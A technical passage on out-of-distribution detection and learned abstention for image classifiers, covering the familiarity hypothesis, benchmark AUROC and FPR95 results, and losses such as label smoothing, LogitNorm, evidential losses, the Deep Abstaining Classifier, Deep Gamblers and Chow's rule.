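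Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions of the hypothesis. One was that the largest logit should detect unfamiliar images better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.883 for the largest logit, 0.878 for plain confidence and 0.597 for the distance.

The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make the image look new to the network. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. This is weaker evidence, because a network that detected novelty directly might also react to a large blurred patch.

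The third was that training on extra classes would help by giving the network more specific features. They trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, and tested both on the remaining ten. The extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. More varied training could also have helped the network represent new objects, but the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588 with the extra classes. This suggests that the network became only slightly better at representing them.

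The hypothesis predicts high confidence wherever familiar features are present. A photograph containing both a known and an unknown object should get high confidence because of the known one. New classes that resemble the training classes should also be hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes this as a "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake such classes for known ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) also reports results consistent with the hypothesis. Characters from other alphabets share more features with digits than noise does, and they are harder for a network trained on digits to detect as unfamiliar.

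The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on smoothed noise than on photographs of new classes, possibly because the noise activated learned features of colour or texture that a person wouldn't notice. This apparent counterexample therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers need to measure the features themselves, as Dietterich and Guyer did, instead of judging similarity by eye.

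### Recent benchmark results

Plain confidence is still a standard baseline in current benchmarks. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy. "Near" sets contain new classes that resemble the training classes, and "far" sets are less similar to the training data.

| Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
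|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.732 | 73.6% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.821 | 54.1% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.917 | 29.6% |
| Textures | Far | 0.872 | 50.6% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.889 | 37.4% |

The near sets are harder on average, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. For SSB-hard, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports nearly the same AUROC, 0.721 for a ResNet-50 and 0.711 for a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. Dietterich and Guyer got 0.718 on a hard set of new ImageNet classes, so plain confidence doesn't seem to have become much better at this task.

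Results on the far sets vary more between papers. The average FPR95 across the three far sets in the table is 39.2%, but *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 51.5% for the same score, architecture and test sets. The networks probably had different trained weights. If so, a single benchmark figure depends as much on the particular network as on the score.

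Other scores computed from the same network can detect unfamiliar inputs better than plain confidence. In the same 2026 comparison, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, had an average FPR95 of 26.3% on the far sets. But *ImageNet-OOD* found that several newer scores were clearly better than plain confidence on OpenImage-O but not on its own set of new classes, where differences in style are small. Plain confidence was also better than these scores at detecting the classifier's mistakes. In the *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch* experiments, a variant of confidence based on class centroids did better than plain confidence on far sets, especially Textures, but worse on SSB-hard.

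All these benchmarks measure ranking, so they don't show whether modern ImageNet networks are less overconfident than the small networks of 2016 and 2018.

Plain confidence is harder to assess for large pretrained models because researchers often use other scores. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on 142 million images, with a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it reports an AUROC of 0.927 and an FPR95 of 28.0% on Textures. These results are better than the ResNet-50 results above, but both the model and the score differ. Comparing confidence and distance within the same pretrained classifier would separate the two effects.

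## Would a different classification loss remove the problem?

No loss computed only on labelled digits, including cross-entropy, directly constrains a digit classifier's output for a shoe. A different loss can still affect that output, because it changes the weights that produce it. Some losses lower confidence on every input, which can improve calibration, but this helps a confidence threshold separate shoes from digits only if confidence falls further on shoes.

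### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling keeps the loss and the trained weights, and divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature. The designer fits T on held-out labelled examples. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) report in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.032 to 0.007 for a CIFAR-10 network and from 0.117 to 0.022 for a CIFAR-100 network.

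Dividing the logits by the temperature T doesn't change which one is largest, so accuracy stays the same. The fit uses only familiar examples, so T may be far from the value that unfamiliar inputs would need.

The ranking by confidence also stays the same with two classes, but it can change with more. At a very high temperature, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, which gives

confidence ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

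When T is large, ranking inputs by confidence means ranking them by how far the top logit is above the average logit. At T = 1, the closest competing logits matter much more.

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, uses a temperature of 1,000 and also alters each image slightly. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it improved the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 40.3% but worsened AUROC from 0.916 to 0.872. On CIFAR-100, it improved both FPR95, from 79.8% to 70.7%, and AUROC, from 0.751 to 0.814. These tests don't separate the effect of the temperature from that of altering the images.

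### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the targets. With smoothing α, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. For α = 0.1 and ten classes, these are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss on an example is lowest when the softmax output equals the target, so the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.5

The general formula is ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α), which gives 9.1 for a thousand classes. The table compares the two losses for ten classes when the nine wrong logits are equal.

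| Logit gap | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.5 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

With label smoothing, training no longer pushes the logits on training examples to grow without limit, but label smoothing does not limit the gap between logits for an input unlike those examples, such as a shoe.

Label smoothing can also make confidence a worse guide to errors. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied selective classification, which rejects low-confidence answers to avoid mistakes. They trained ImageNet classifiers and a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, varying only the smoothing strength α between runs. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the classifier answered on most or all images, but it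 made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and more so at higher α. Keeping the error rate among accepted ImageNet photographs down to 1% required rejecting nearly all the photographs.

Xia and colleagues trace this to the gradient. Smoothing adds the following term to the derivative of the loss with respect to the top logit, where P_error is the probability that the predicted class is wrong:

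α(1 − P_error) − α/K

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, this is 0.09 if the prediction is certainly right and 0.04 if it is wrong half the time. Gradient descent therefore pushes the top logit down harder on answers that are more likely to be right. The argument concerns single training steps, but it is consistent with the trained ResNet-50, whose wrong answers tended to have larger top logits than right answers with the same confidence.

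The harm was greater on images in unfamiliar styles. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence.

| Smoothing α | Sketches accepted | Errors among accepted sketches | Errors among all accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 8.5% |
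| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 10.0% |

The sketches belong to known classes, so this is only indirect evidence about shoes. Still, it shows that a loss designed to reduce confidence can increase the number of confident errors accepted at a fixed acceptance rate. Dividing each logit vector by its length after training, and ranking images by the largest normalised logit, largely reversed this effect, but made little difference to networks trained with plain cross-entropy.

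### Fixing the logit norm during training

Wei and colleagues propose LogitNorm, which divides the logit vector f by its length ‖f‖ during training. The vector's direction alone determines the predicted class, but once that class is correct, cross-entropy falls as the length grows. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the length grew both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for images of house numbers, which the network never trained on.

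LogitNorm replaces the cross-entropy loss on an example with

−log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k / (τ‖f‖)) ]

where y is the correct class and τ is a constant. The softmax now always receives a vector of length 1/τ. Lengthening f has no effect on the loss, so training can lower it only by turning f towards the correct class.

If τ is too large, the loss can't become small. With ten classes, a logit vector of length L allows a gap of at most 1.054L between one logit and nine equal others. At τ = 1, the length is 1, so confidence during training can't exceed 0.24 and the loss can't fall below 1.42. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives a length of 25 and allows confidence within a ten-billionth of 1.

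At test time the network applies softmax to the original logits f, without normalising them. Confidence then depends on the length ‖f‖, even though increasing ‖f‖ alone never lowered the training loss. The next table gives average norms for three CIFAR-10 networks, one of them trained with cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to ‖f‖. The confidence columns give the highest confidence possible for a logit vector of average length. FPR95 is averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

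| Training loss | Norm, CIFAR-10 | Norm, house numbers | Highest confidence, CIFAR-10 | Highest confidence, house numbers | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 15.7% |

The norm penalty shortened the vectors for CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers by similar proportions, and detection got worse. With LogitNorm, the vectors for house numbers were only a third as long as those for the photographs. The formula doesn't explain this difference, because it ignores length and training includes no house numbers. The reason may be that house numbers activate familiar features more weakly, as Dietterich and Guyer measured on new classes, but average norms can't confirm this.

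LogitNorm also lowers confidence far too much on familiar images. The CIFAR-10 network was about 95% accurate, but its calibration error was 0.670, which implies an average confidence of around 0.28. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.004, slightly below the cross-entropy network's 0.007. The confidences therefore need rescaling before they can be read as probabilities.

The improvement in detection varied widely between test sets. These are the FPR95 values for four of the six sets, with the average for all six:

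| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: LogitNorm | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | CIFAR-100: LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-C (cropped scenes) | 33.3% | 2.4% | 67.9% | 13.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.3% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 60.2% | 31.6% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Average of six sets | 49.5% | 15.7% | 79.8% | 58.5% |

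On CIFAR-100, LSUN-C and SVHN accounted for two thirds of the average improvement, while Places365 hardly changed. Accuracy stayed about the same on both training sets. Wei and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, averaged five runs, and chose τ using Gaussian noise as the unfamiliar data. The six unfamiliar test sets contain textures, scenes and house numbers, so the results don't cover new object classes that closely resemble the training classes.

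Using the energy score instead of softmax confidence recovers part of the gain without retraining. The energy score uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which softmax discards when it divides by that sum. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the energy score reached an average FPR95 of 26.8%. The cross-entropy network's logits therefore contain information about unfamiliar inputs that its confidence does not reflect.

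LogitNorm doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data either. At test time the logits still come from a ReLU network, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about rays applies to them.

### Focal loss, squared error and Generative Cross-Entropy

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its usual loss, so training concentrates on examples that the network still gets wrong. If inputs that look alike always have the same label, the loss still falls until p reaches 1. If their labels vary, the output that minimizes the loss is less confident than the true frequency. For example, if 90% of scans with a certain shape are 7s and the rest are 1s, two-class focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the probability of "7" is about 0.69.

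Like cross-entropy, squared error on the softmax probabilities (the Brier loss) is minimized by the posterior. But it can't exceed 2 on any example, so it penalizes confident mistakes much less than cross-entropy does.

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, compare both with a new loss meant for small training sets. They start from the probability of the image given its label and use Bayes' rule to express it through the classifier's ordinary outputs. For an example x_i with label y_i, the loss is

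−log [ p(y_i|x_i) / Σ_j p(y_i|x_j) ]

where the sum runs over the batch, the small group of training examples used in one step. Suppose a scan of a 7 gets a probability of 0.9 for "7" and the other images in the batch get 0.1 in total for "7". The ratio is 0.9 and the loss is 0.105. Multiplying the probability of "7" by the same factor on every image in the batch leaves the ratio unchanged.

The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks that use plain confidence as the score, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. The calibration errors are for networks trained on 5,000 images.

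| Training loss | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.861 ± 0.005 | 0.882 ± 0.032 | 0.078 |
| Focal loss | 0.861 ± 0.006 | 0.873 ± 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Squared error | 0.866 ± 0.002 | 0.933 ± 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Generative Cross-Entropy | 0.870 ± 0.001 | 0.943 ± 0.013 | 0.068 |

Focal loss cut the calibration error by more than 40% without improving detection. Squared error barely changed calibration, but raised the AUROC on house numbers by about 0.05. Generative Cross-Entropy had the best AUROC in both columns. On house numbers, it beat cross-entropy by 0.061, about twice the variation of the cross-entropy runs, but it beat squared error by only 0.010, which is smaller than its own variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those of CIFAR-10, it beat cross-entropy by less than 0.01.

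All these networks also trained on blended images with labels blended to match, a common form of data augmentation. So the baseline already had softer targets than it would have had with plain cross-entropy on unaltered labels.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the expected Generative Cross-Entropy is lowest only at the true posterior. It therefore has the same optimum as cross-entropy, and it also gives zero weight to inputs outside the training distribution. On clearly labelled examples the posterior is 0 or 1, so the logits can still grow without limit. Zhan and colleagues attribute the better detection to the comparison within each batch, because an answer has to be confident relative to the other images. But training batches contain no unfamiliar images, and the test score doesn't compare images, so any effect on images of house numbers has to come indirectly,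 through the features the network learns.

### Evidential losses

Evidential losses are designed to help a network distinguish an ambiguous digit from a shoe by changing what the network outputs. The network gives each class a positive number a_k, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class k is a_k divided by the sum of all the numbers, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower.

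For the classes 7, 1 and 4, an output of (50, 50, 1) would suit a scan halfway between a 7 and a 1. An output of (1, 1, 1) would suit a shoe, because it makes every list of probabilities for the three classes equally plausible. An output of (100, 100, 100) gives the same average probabilities as (1, 1, 1) but corresponds to near certainty that the three classes are equally likely.

Finding a loss that leads to these outputs is difficult. A natural choice is to average the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution. For a fair coin, a flat distribution over the probability of heads has an average loss of 1, while certainty that this probability is 0.5 has a loss of only 0.693. Because −log is a convex function, replacing any distribution with certainty about its average never increases the loss. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* points out that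 complete certainty therefore minimises the loss, whatever the sample size. After a single toss that lands heads, the loss is lowest when the model is certain that the coin always lands heads.

Many evidential methods therefore add a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from a flat distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the minimum for a wide class of these losses. With cross-entropy and a flat starting distribution, it is

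a_k = 1 + p(k|x)/λ

For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, this gives (6, 6). A Bayesian who starts from a flat distribution reaches (6, 6) after five heads and five tails, and (501, 501) after 500 of each. The evidential loss has its minimum at (6, 6) even after a million tosses, so λ in effect fixes the amount of evidence in advance. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on more and more real images, test accuracy rose but measured uncertainty stayed almost constant.

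They also report that the proofs in *Pitfalls* wrongly set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to 0 instead of minus infinity. With the correct value, complete certainty has an infinite penalty for any positive λ, so it can't be the minimum. The objection still holds in a different form, because the stated uncertainty still doesn't depend on the number of examples.

The simulation in *Pitfalls* doesn't fit that conclusion well. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the average entropy fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000. The entropies are also nearly equal in most cases with the same ratio of tosses to λ. This is what would happen if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole sample instead of once per toss. In that case, uncertainty shrinks as it should.

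The formula for a_k applies only where there are training data. For an unfamiliar input such as a shoe, the network can output any positive numbers, just as an ordinary classifier can output any logits. Some evidential methods add unfamiliar training examples with a flat target, and others compute the a_k from an estimate of the input density. In detection tests, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for either approach. They argue that evidential networks are better understood as detectors trained to give familiar inputs a large sum of a_k. Consistent with this, detection on CIFAR-10 improved as they lowered λ, which raises the target sum for familiar images.

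Meinert and colleagues, cited in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), argue that practitioners should treat evidential learning as a useful heuristic, not as an exact measurement of epistemic uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting uncertainty as relative, not absolute. A threshold on relative uncertainty can separate shoes from digits if the shoes score higher, but minimising the loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

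Shen and colleagues address the problem by training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The method was among the best in their detection tests, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100, but it requires training all the other networks first.

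## What must an abstention option cost for a classifier to learn to use it?

A digit classifier can learn to use an extra "none of these" output only if abstaining lowers its training loss on some examples. The penalty for abstaining must be high enough that the classifier doesn't abstain on everything, but low enough that it sometimes abstains.

### An output that is never the correct answer

For the scan of a 7 with logits of 4, 1 and 0, adding an abstention output with a logit of 0 lowers the probability of "7" from 0.936 to 0.920 and raises the loss from 0.066 to 0.083. In general, an abstention probability of q leaves 1 − q for the real classes, which adds −log(1 − q) to the loss. If no training example is labeled "abstain", cross-entropy is therefore lowest at q = 0.

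The target for abstention is 0 on every example, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the abstention logit is q, here 0.017. This derivative is always positive, so every training example pushes the logit down. None of these examples is a shoe, but training also lowers the abstention output's bias, which applies to every input, so the abstention probability for a shoe will probably be tiny too.

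### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If the most likely class has a true probability of p, answering with that class gives an average loss of 1 − p. Abstaining is therefore better when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

This is Chow's rule. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

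The rule also applies to rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.8. Compared with a correct answer, an error is 5 points worse and abstaining is 1 point worse, so c is 1/5.

With K classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 1/K, so a classifier that follows Chow's rule never abstains if the abstention cost c is 1 − 1/K or more. For the classifier to abstain at all, c must be below 0.9 with ten classes and below 0.5 with two.

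Chow's rule requires no change to training, because a designer can apply the threshold to the trained classifier's confidence. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) reviews 76 papers on neural networks that can decline to answer, most of which add the rejection step after training.

But the rule is optimal only if confidence equals the true probability. A classifier that is 99% confident that a picture of a shoe is a 7 won't abstain at any ordinary threshold. Some researchers therefore train the abstention output together with the class outputs, so that it can respond to features that confidence doesn't reflect.

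### The Deep Abstaining Classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, proposed a loss that charges for abstention directly. Let H be the cross-entropy over the real classes, after dividing their probabilities by 1 − q so that they add up to one. The loss on an example is

(1 − q)H + a log(1/(1 − q))

where a is a weight that the designer chooses. Raising q reduces the first term, the classification loss, but increases the second, the charge for abstaining.

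The derivative of the loss with respect to q is a/(1 − q) − H. At q = 0 this is a − H, so abstention lowers the loss only if H is greater than a. The loss is then lowest where the derivative is zero, at q = 1 − a/H.

| Probability of the correct class | H | Best q, a = 0.5 | Best q, a = 1 | Best q, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (blind guess among ten) | 2.30 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
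| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The classifier abstains when the abstention output, q, is larger than every class output. When the classifier can only guess blindly and the weight a is 0.5, q is 0.78 and each digit's output is about 0.02, so it abstains. When a is above about 2.1, q is smaller than each digit's output, so the classifier guesses a digit instead.

If inputs that look alike have different labels, H is the average cross-entropy over those labels, and it can't be lower than their entropy. The policy therefore differs slightly from Chow's rule, which depends only on the top class's true probability. Suppose that probability is 0.6 and a single other class has the remaining 0.4. The entropy is 0.67, so with a = 0.8 the best q is 0. If nine other classes share the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 1.55 and the best q is 0.48, which is enough to abstain. Chow's rule would treat both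 inputs the same way.

### Always abstaining and never abstaining

At the start of training with ten classes, H is about 2.30 on every example, including the easy ones. If a is 0.01, the best q is 0.996 for all of them. The gradient that trains the class outputs is proportional to 1 − q, so it shrinks to about 0.4% of its usual size. The network can get stuck abstaining on everything because it has barely begun to learn the classes.

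The opposite failure comes later in training. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that gradient descent never lowers the correct class's logit, even on examples where the network abstains. The network therefore keeps learning those examples, so H keeps falling. Once H is below a on an example, training pushes q towards zero. A large network can memorise wrong labels too, so it eventually stops abstaining on mislabelled examples.

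The researchers conclude that with any fixed weight, the abstention rate tends to either 0 or 1 as training continues. They only sketch the proof, which seems to assume that the network can memorise every label. If identical inputs had conflicting labels, H could not fall below the entropy of those labels, and abstention could persist. Their experiments with fixed weights did show all-or-nothing behaviour, and abstention dropped sharply when the learning rate fell at epochs 60 and 120.

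To avoid the first failure, they train without abstention for the first 20 epochs and keep a running average of (1 − q)H, the weight below which abstention would increase. They then set the weight a to 1/64 of that average and raise it by the same amount every epoch. If the average is 1.28, a starts at 0.02, so the classifier at first abstains on all but the easiest examples. It answers more examples as H falls and a rises.

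This schedule doesn't prevent memorisation, so the researchers choose which epoch's network to keep by monitoring the class outputs' loss on validation examples.

Another option is to choose the abstention rate and let training find the weight. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, do this with a controller that adjusts a during training. Their loss is

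−log(p_y + q) − a log(1 − q)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The first term treats abstention as "not wrong", so without the second term the network could reach zero loss by always abstaining. On an example where abstention pays, the loss is lowest when p_y + q equals 1/(1 + a). With a = 0.25, this total is 0.8.

They tested the method on artificial maps of sea surface temperature, sorted into ten classes. In one test, 5% of the labels were wrong. When the network answered between 40% and 80% of the examples, its best runs were about as accurate as networks trained with the wrong labels removed. Across all their tests, the largest improvement over the best ordinary network with a confidence threshold was 4.5 percentage points.

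SelectiveNet, which Hasan and colleagues describe, sets a target for coverage, the share of examples the classifier answers. If coverage falls below the target, the loss increases in proportion to the square of the shortfall.

### Smudges and monkeys

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested their classifier on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. Between epochs 120 and 150, the classifier abstained on about 10% of the training images. At its best validation epoch, it abstained on most of the smudged test images and almost no others. When they showed it one of the smudged test images without the smudge, it gave the correct class.

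After another cut in the learning rate at epoch 160, the network started to memorise the random labels, so its success at spotting smudges depended on stopping training at the right time.

In a harder version, the researchers randomised the labels of all the monkeys and left the other classes unchanged. The classifier abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set and on far fewer images of other animals and objects. An ordinary network trained on the same data labelled many monkeys with at least 90% confidence, and most of those labels were wrong. Chow's rule, which applies a confidence threshold, would have accepted them, so in this case training an abstention output prevented errors that Chow's rule would have missed.

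The classifier can also help clean a training set. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the researchers removed the examples that its class outputs still got wrong, then trained a new network on the rest. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.3%, compared with 88.9% when they removed exactly the examples with corrupted labels. On CIFAR-100 with 80% random labels, the method discarded 87% of the training set, and a third of the remaining labels were still wrong. Accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.2%.

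### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a series of bets. The classifier divides one unit of money among the classes and keeps a share q. A bet on the correct class pays o times the stake, and all other bets lose. The loss is minus the logarithm of the money left afterwards:

−log(o p_y + q)

Putting all the probability on abstention gives a loss of 0, putting it all on the correct class gives a loss of −log o, and putting it all on a wrong class gives an infinite loss.

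We can find the best bet for a class with a true probability of p. If the classifier bets b on it and keeps the rest, the expected loss is

−p log(1 + (o − 1)b) − (1 − p) log(1 − b)

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (op − 1)/(o − 1), or no bet at all if p is below 1/o. For payoffs of up to 2, betting on other classes as well can't improve on this. With o = 1.25, the best bets are:

| True probability of the top class | Bet on it | Kept, q |
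|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The classifier abstains when p is below 1/o, where o is the payoff. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c = 1 − 1/o, so a payoff of 1.25 corresponds to a cost of 0.2.

The effective threshold also depends on how the designer uses q. Liu and colleagues set a cutoff on q after training, using validation examples to reach the coverage they want. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a fixed rule, which accepts an answer if o times the largest class probability exceeds q. With the best bets, this rule accepts only when p is above 2/(1 + o). For o = 1.25, the threshold is 0.889, stricter than 0.8.

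Only payoffs between 1 and the number of classes are useful. Below 1, even a winning bet returns less than the stake. With ten classes and a payoff of 11, betting a tenth of the stake on each class returns 1.1 times the stake whatever the answer is, so the classifier never has a reason to abstain by keeping part of the stake.

This loss can also cause the network to abstain on every input. At the start of ten-class training, the correct class gets about a tenth of the money the classifier bets, so each unit bet returns o/10 on average, and keeping the money is better if the payoff o is below 10. In practice, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with payoffs below 6.3 ended up always abstaining. Liu and colleagues solved this by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs. Once the network has memorised an example, betting everything on its label is best, and q goes to zero.

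They compared the method with a plain confidence threshold. The table gives each classifier's percentage of errors on the images it answered, with payoffs of 2.2 for CIFAR-10 and 2.6 for house numbers.

| Images answered | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: Deep Gamblers | House numbers: confidence | House numbers: Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.12 | 3.21 | 3.24 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 3.49 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
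| 90% | 2.89 | 2.19 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.43 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers network made fewer errors even when it answered every input, so abstention doesn't explain the whole improvement. The house-number results are better evidence because the two classifiers have similar error rates when neither abstains. But the gains there are small, and the confidence figures come from an earlier paper.

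In a small test with unfamiliar inputs, Liu and colleagues also trained a network on two overlapping Gaussian classes centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a new cluster at (5, −5) to the test set. Ranking inputs by the entropy of an ordinary network's output rejected the new cluster only after most of the familiar points. Their network rejected it about as readily as points near the boundary between the classes.

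This test doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The point (5, −5) is equally far from both class centres, so the exact posterior is one half for each class. Abstaining there is correct for the same reason as abstaining on a scan halfway between a 1 and a 7. A cluster at (5, 5) would be a better test, because the posterior for one class is almost 1 there and abstaining would not reduce the expected loss.

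### Losses that reproduce Chow's rule

Gradient descent can't minimise the costs in Chow's rule directly, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change any decision. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute, and consistency theory is the study of whether this leads to the right decisions.

Mao describes a loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020. With cross-entropy it is

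−log p_y − (1 − c) log q

Every training example now has two targets: its label, with a weight of 1, and abstention, with a weight of 1 − c. The best output gives each target its share of the total weight, 2 − c, so class k gets p(k|x)/(2 − c) and abstention gets (1 − c)/(2 − c). Abstention is therefore the largest output exactly when every class's true probability is below 1 − c, as in Chow's rule.

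With c = 0.2, the best abstention probability is 0.444 on every input, so the classifier answers only when it gives some class a higher probability than that. It answers when a class has a true probability of 0.9, which becomes 0.5, but not when the most likely class has a true probability of 0.7, which becomes 0.389.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is *Bayes-consistent*, meaning that if its expected value approaches the minimum over all possible functions, the expected cost of errors and abstentions also approaches its minimum. But a real network can represent only some functions, and training never quite reaches the minimum.

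Mao's thesis collects stronger results called H-consistency bounds, where H is the family of functions the network can represent. The bounds use the gap between a network's training loss and the lowest in its family to limit the gap between its expected cost and the lowest in that family. They include a correction for families in which no single function gives the best output for every input.

The thesis also analyses two-stage training, which fits an ordinary classifier first and then the abstention option. Two-stage training gave a lower average cost than the single-stage losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers.

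All of these guarantees concern averages over the training distribution, so they don't cover a digit classifier's answers for shoes.

### Ambiguous examples and unfamiliar ones

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity abstention, for inputs like the scan halfway between a 1 and a 7, from outlier abstention, for inputs like the shoe. When the training set contains only familiar examples, the abstention losses above directly reward only ambiguity abstention.

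The classifier in the monkey experiment learned to abstain on monkeys because it had trained on many of them with contradictory labels, so the experiment is not an exception. If the training set had contained no monkeys, the loss would not have depended on the classifier's output for them.

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) applied the Deep Abstaining Classifier to 1.04 million cancer pathology reports in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*. The classifier had to abstain on 78.5% of the reports to raise its accuracy on tumour type from 78.6% to above 97%. It abstained on nearly all reports of some less common types. The researchers traced errors and confusion to overlapping class definitions, wrong labels, missing information and conflicting evidence, all of which also occur in the training data.

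Even the incentive to abstain on ambiguous examples can disappear during training. Most training images have one clear label, and a large network can memorise the rest. On a memorised example, the best abstention probability q is 0 for both the Deep Abstaining Classifier and Deep Gamblers. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss and c = 0.2, q stays at 0.444, but the classifier still answers because the memorised label gets a higher probability, 0.556. A designer can restore the incentive by adding outliers with "abstain" as their target, but must choose which outliers to use and how much weight to give them.

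### When abstaining is the default

Kang and colleagues got networks to abstain on unfamiliar inputs without training on outliers. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward is 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The network then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

On familiar inputs, the decision to abstain follows Chow's rule. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −4 and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward for naming a class with probability p is 5p − 4, which is above 0 only if p is above 0.8.

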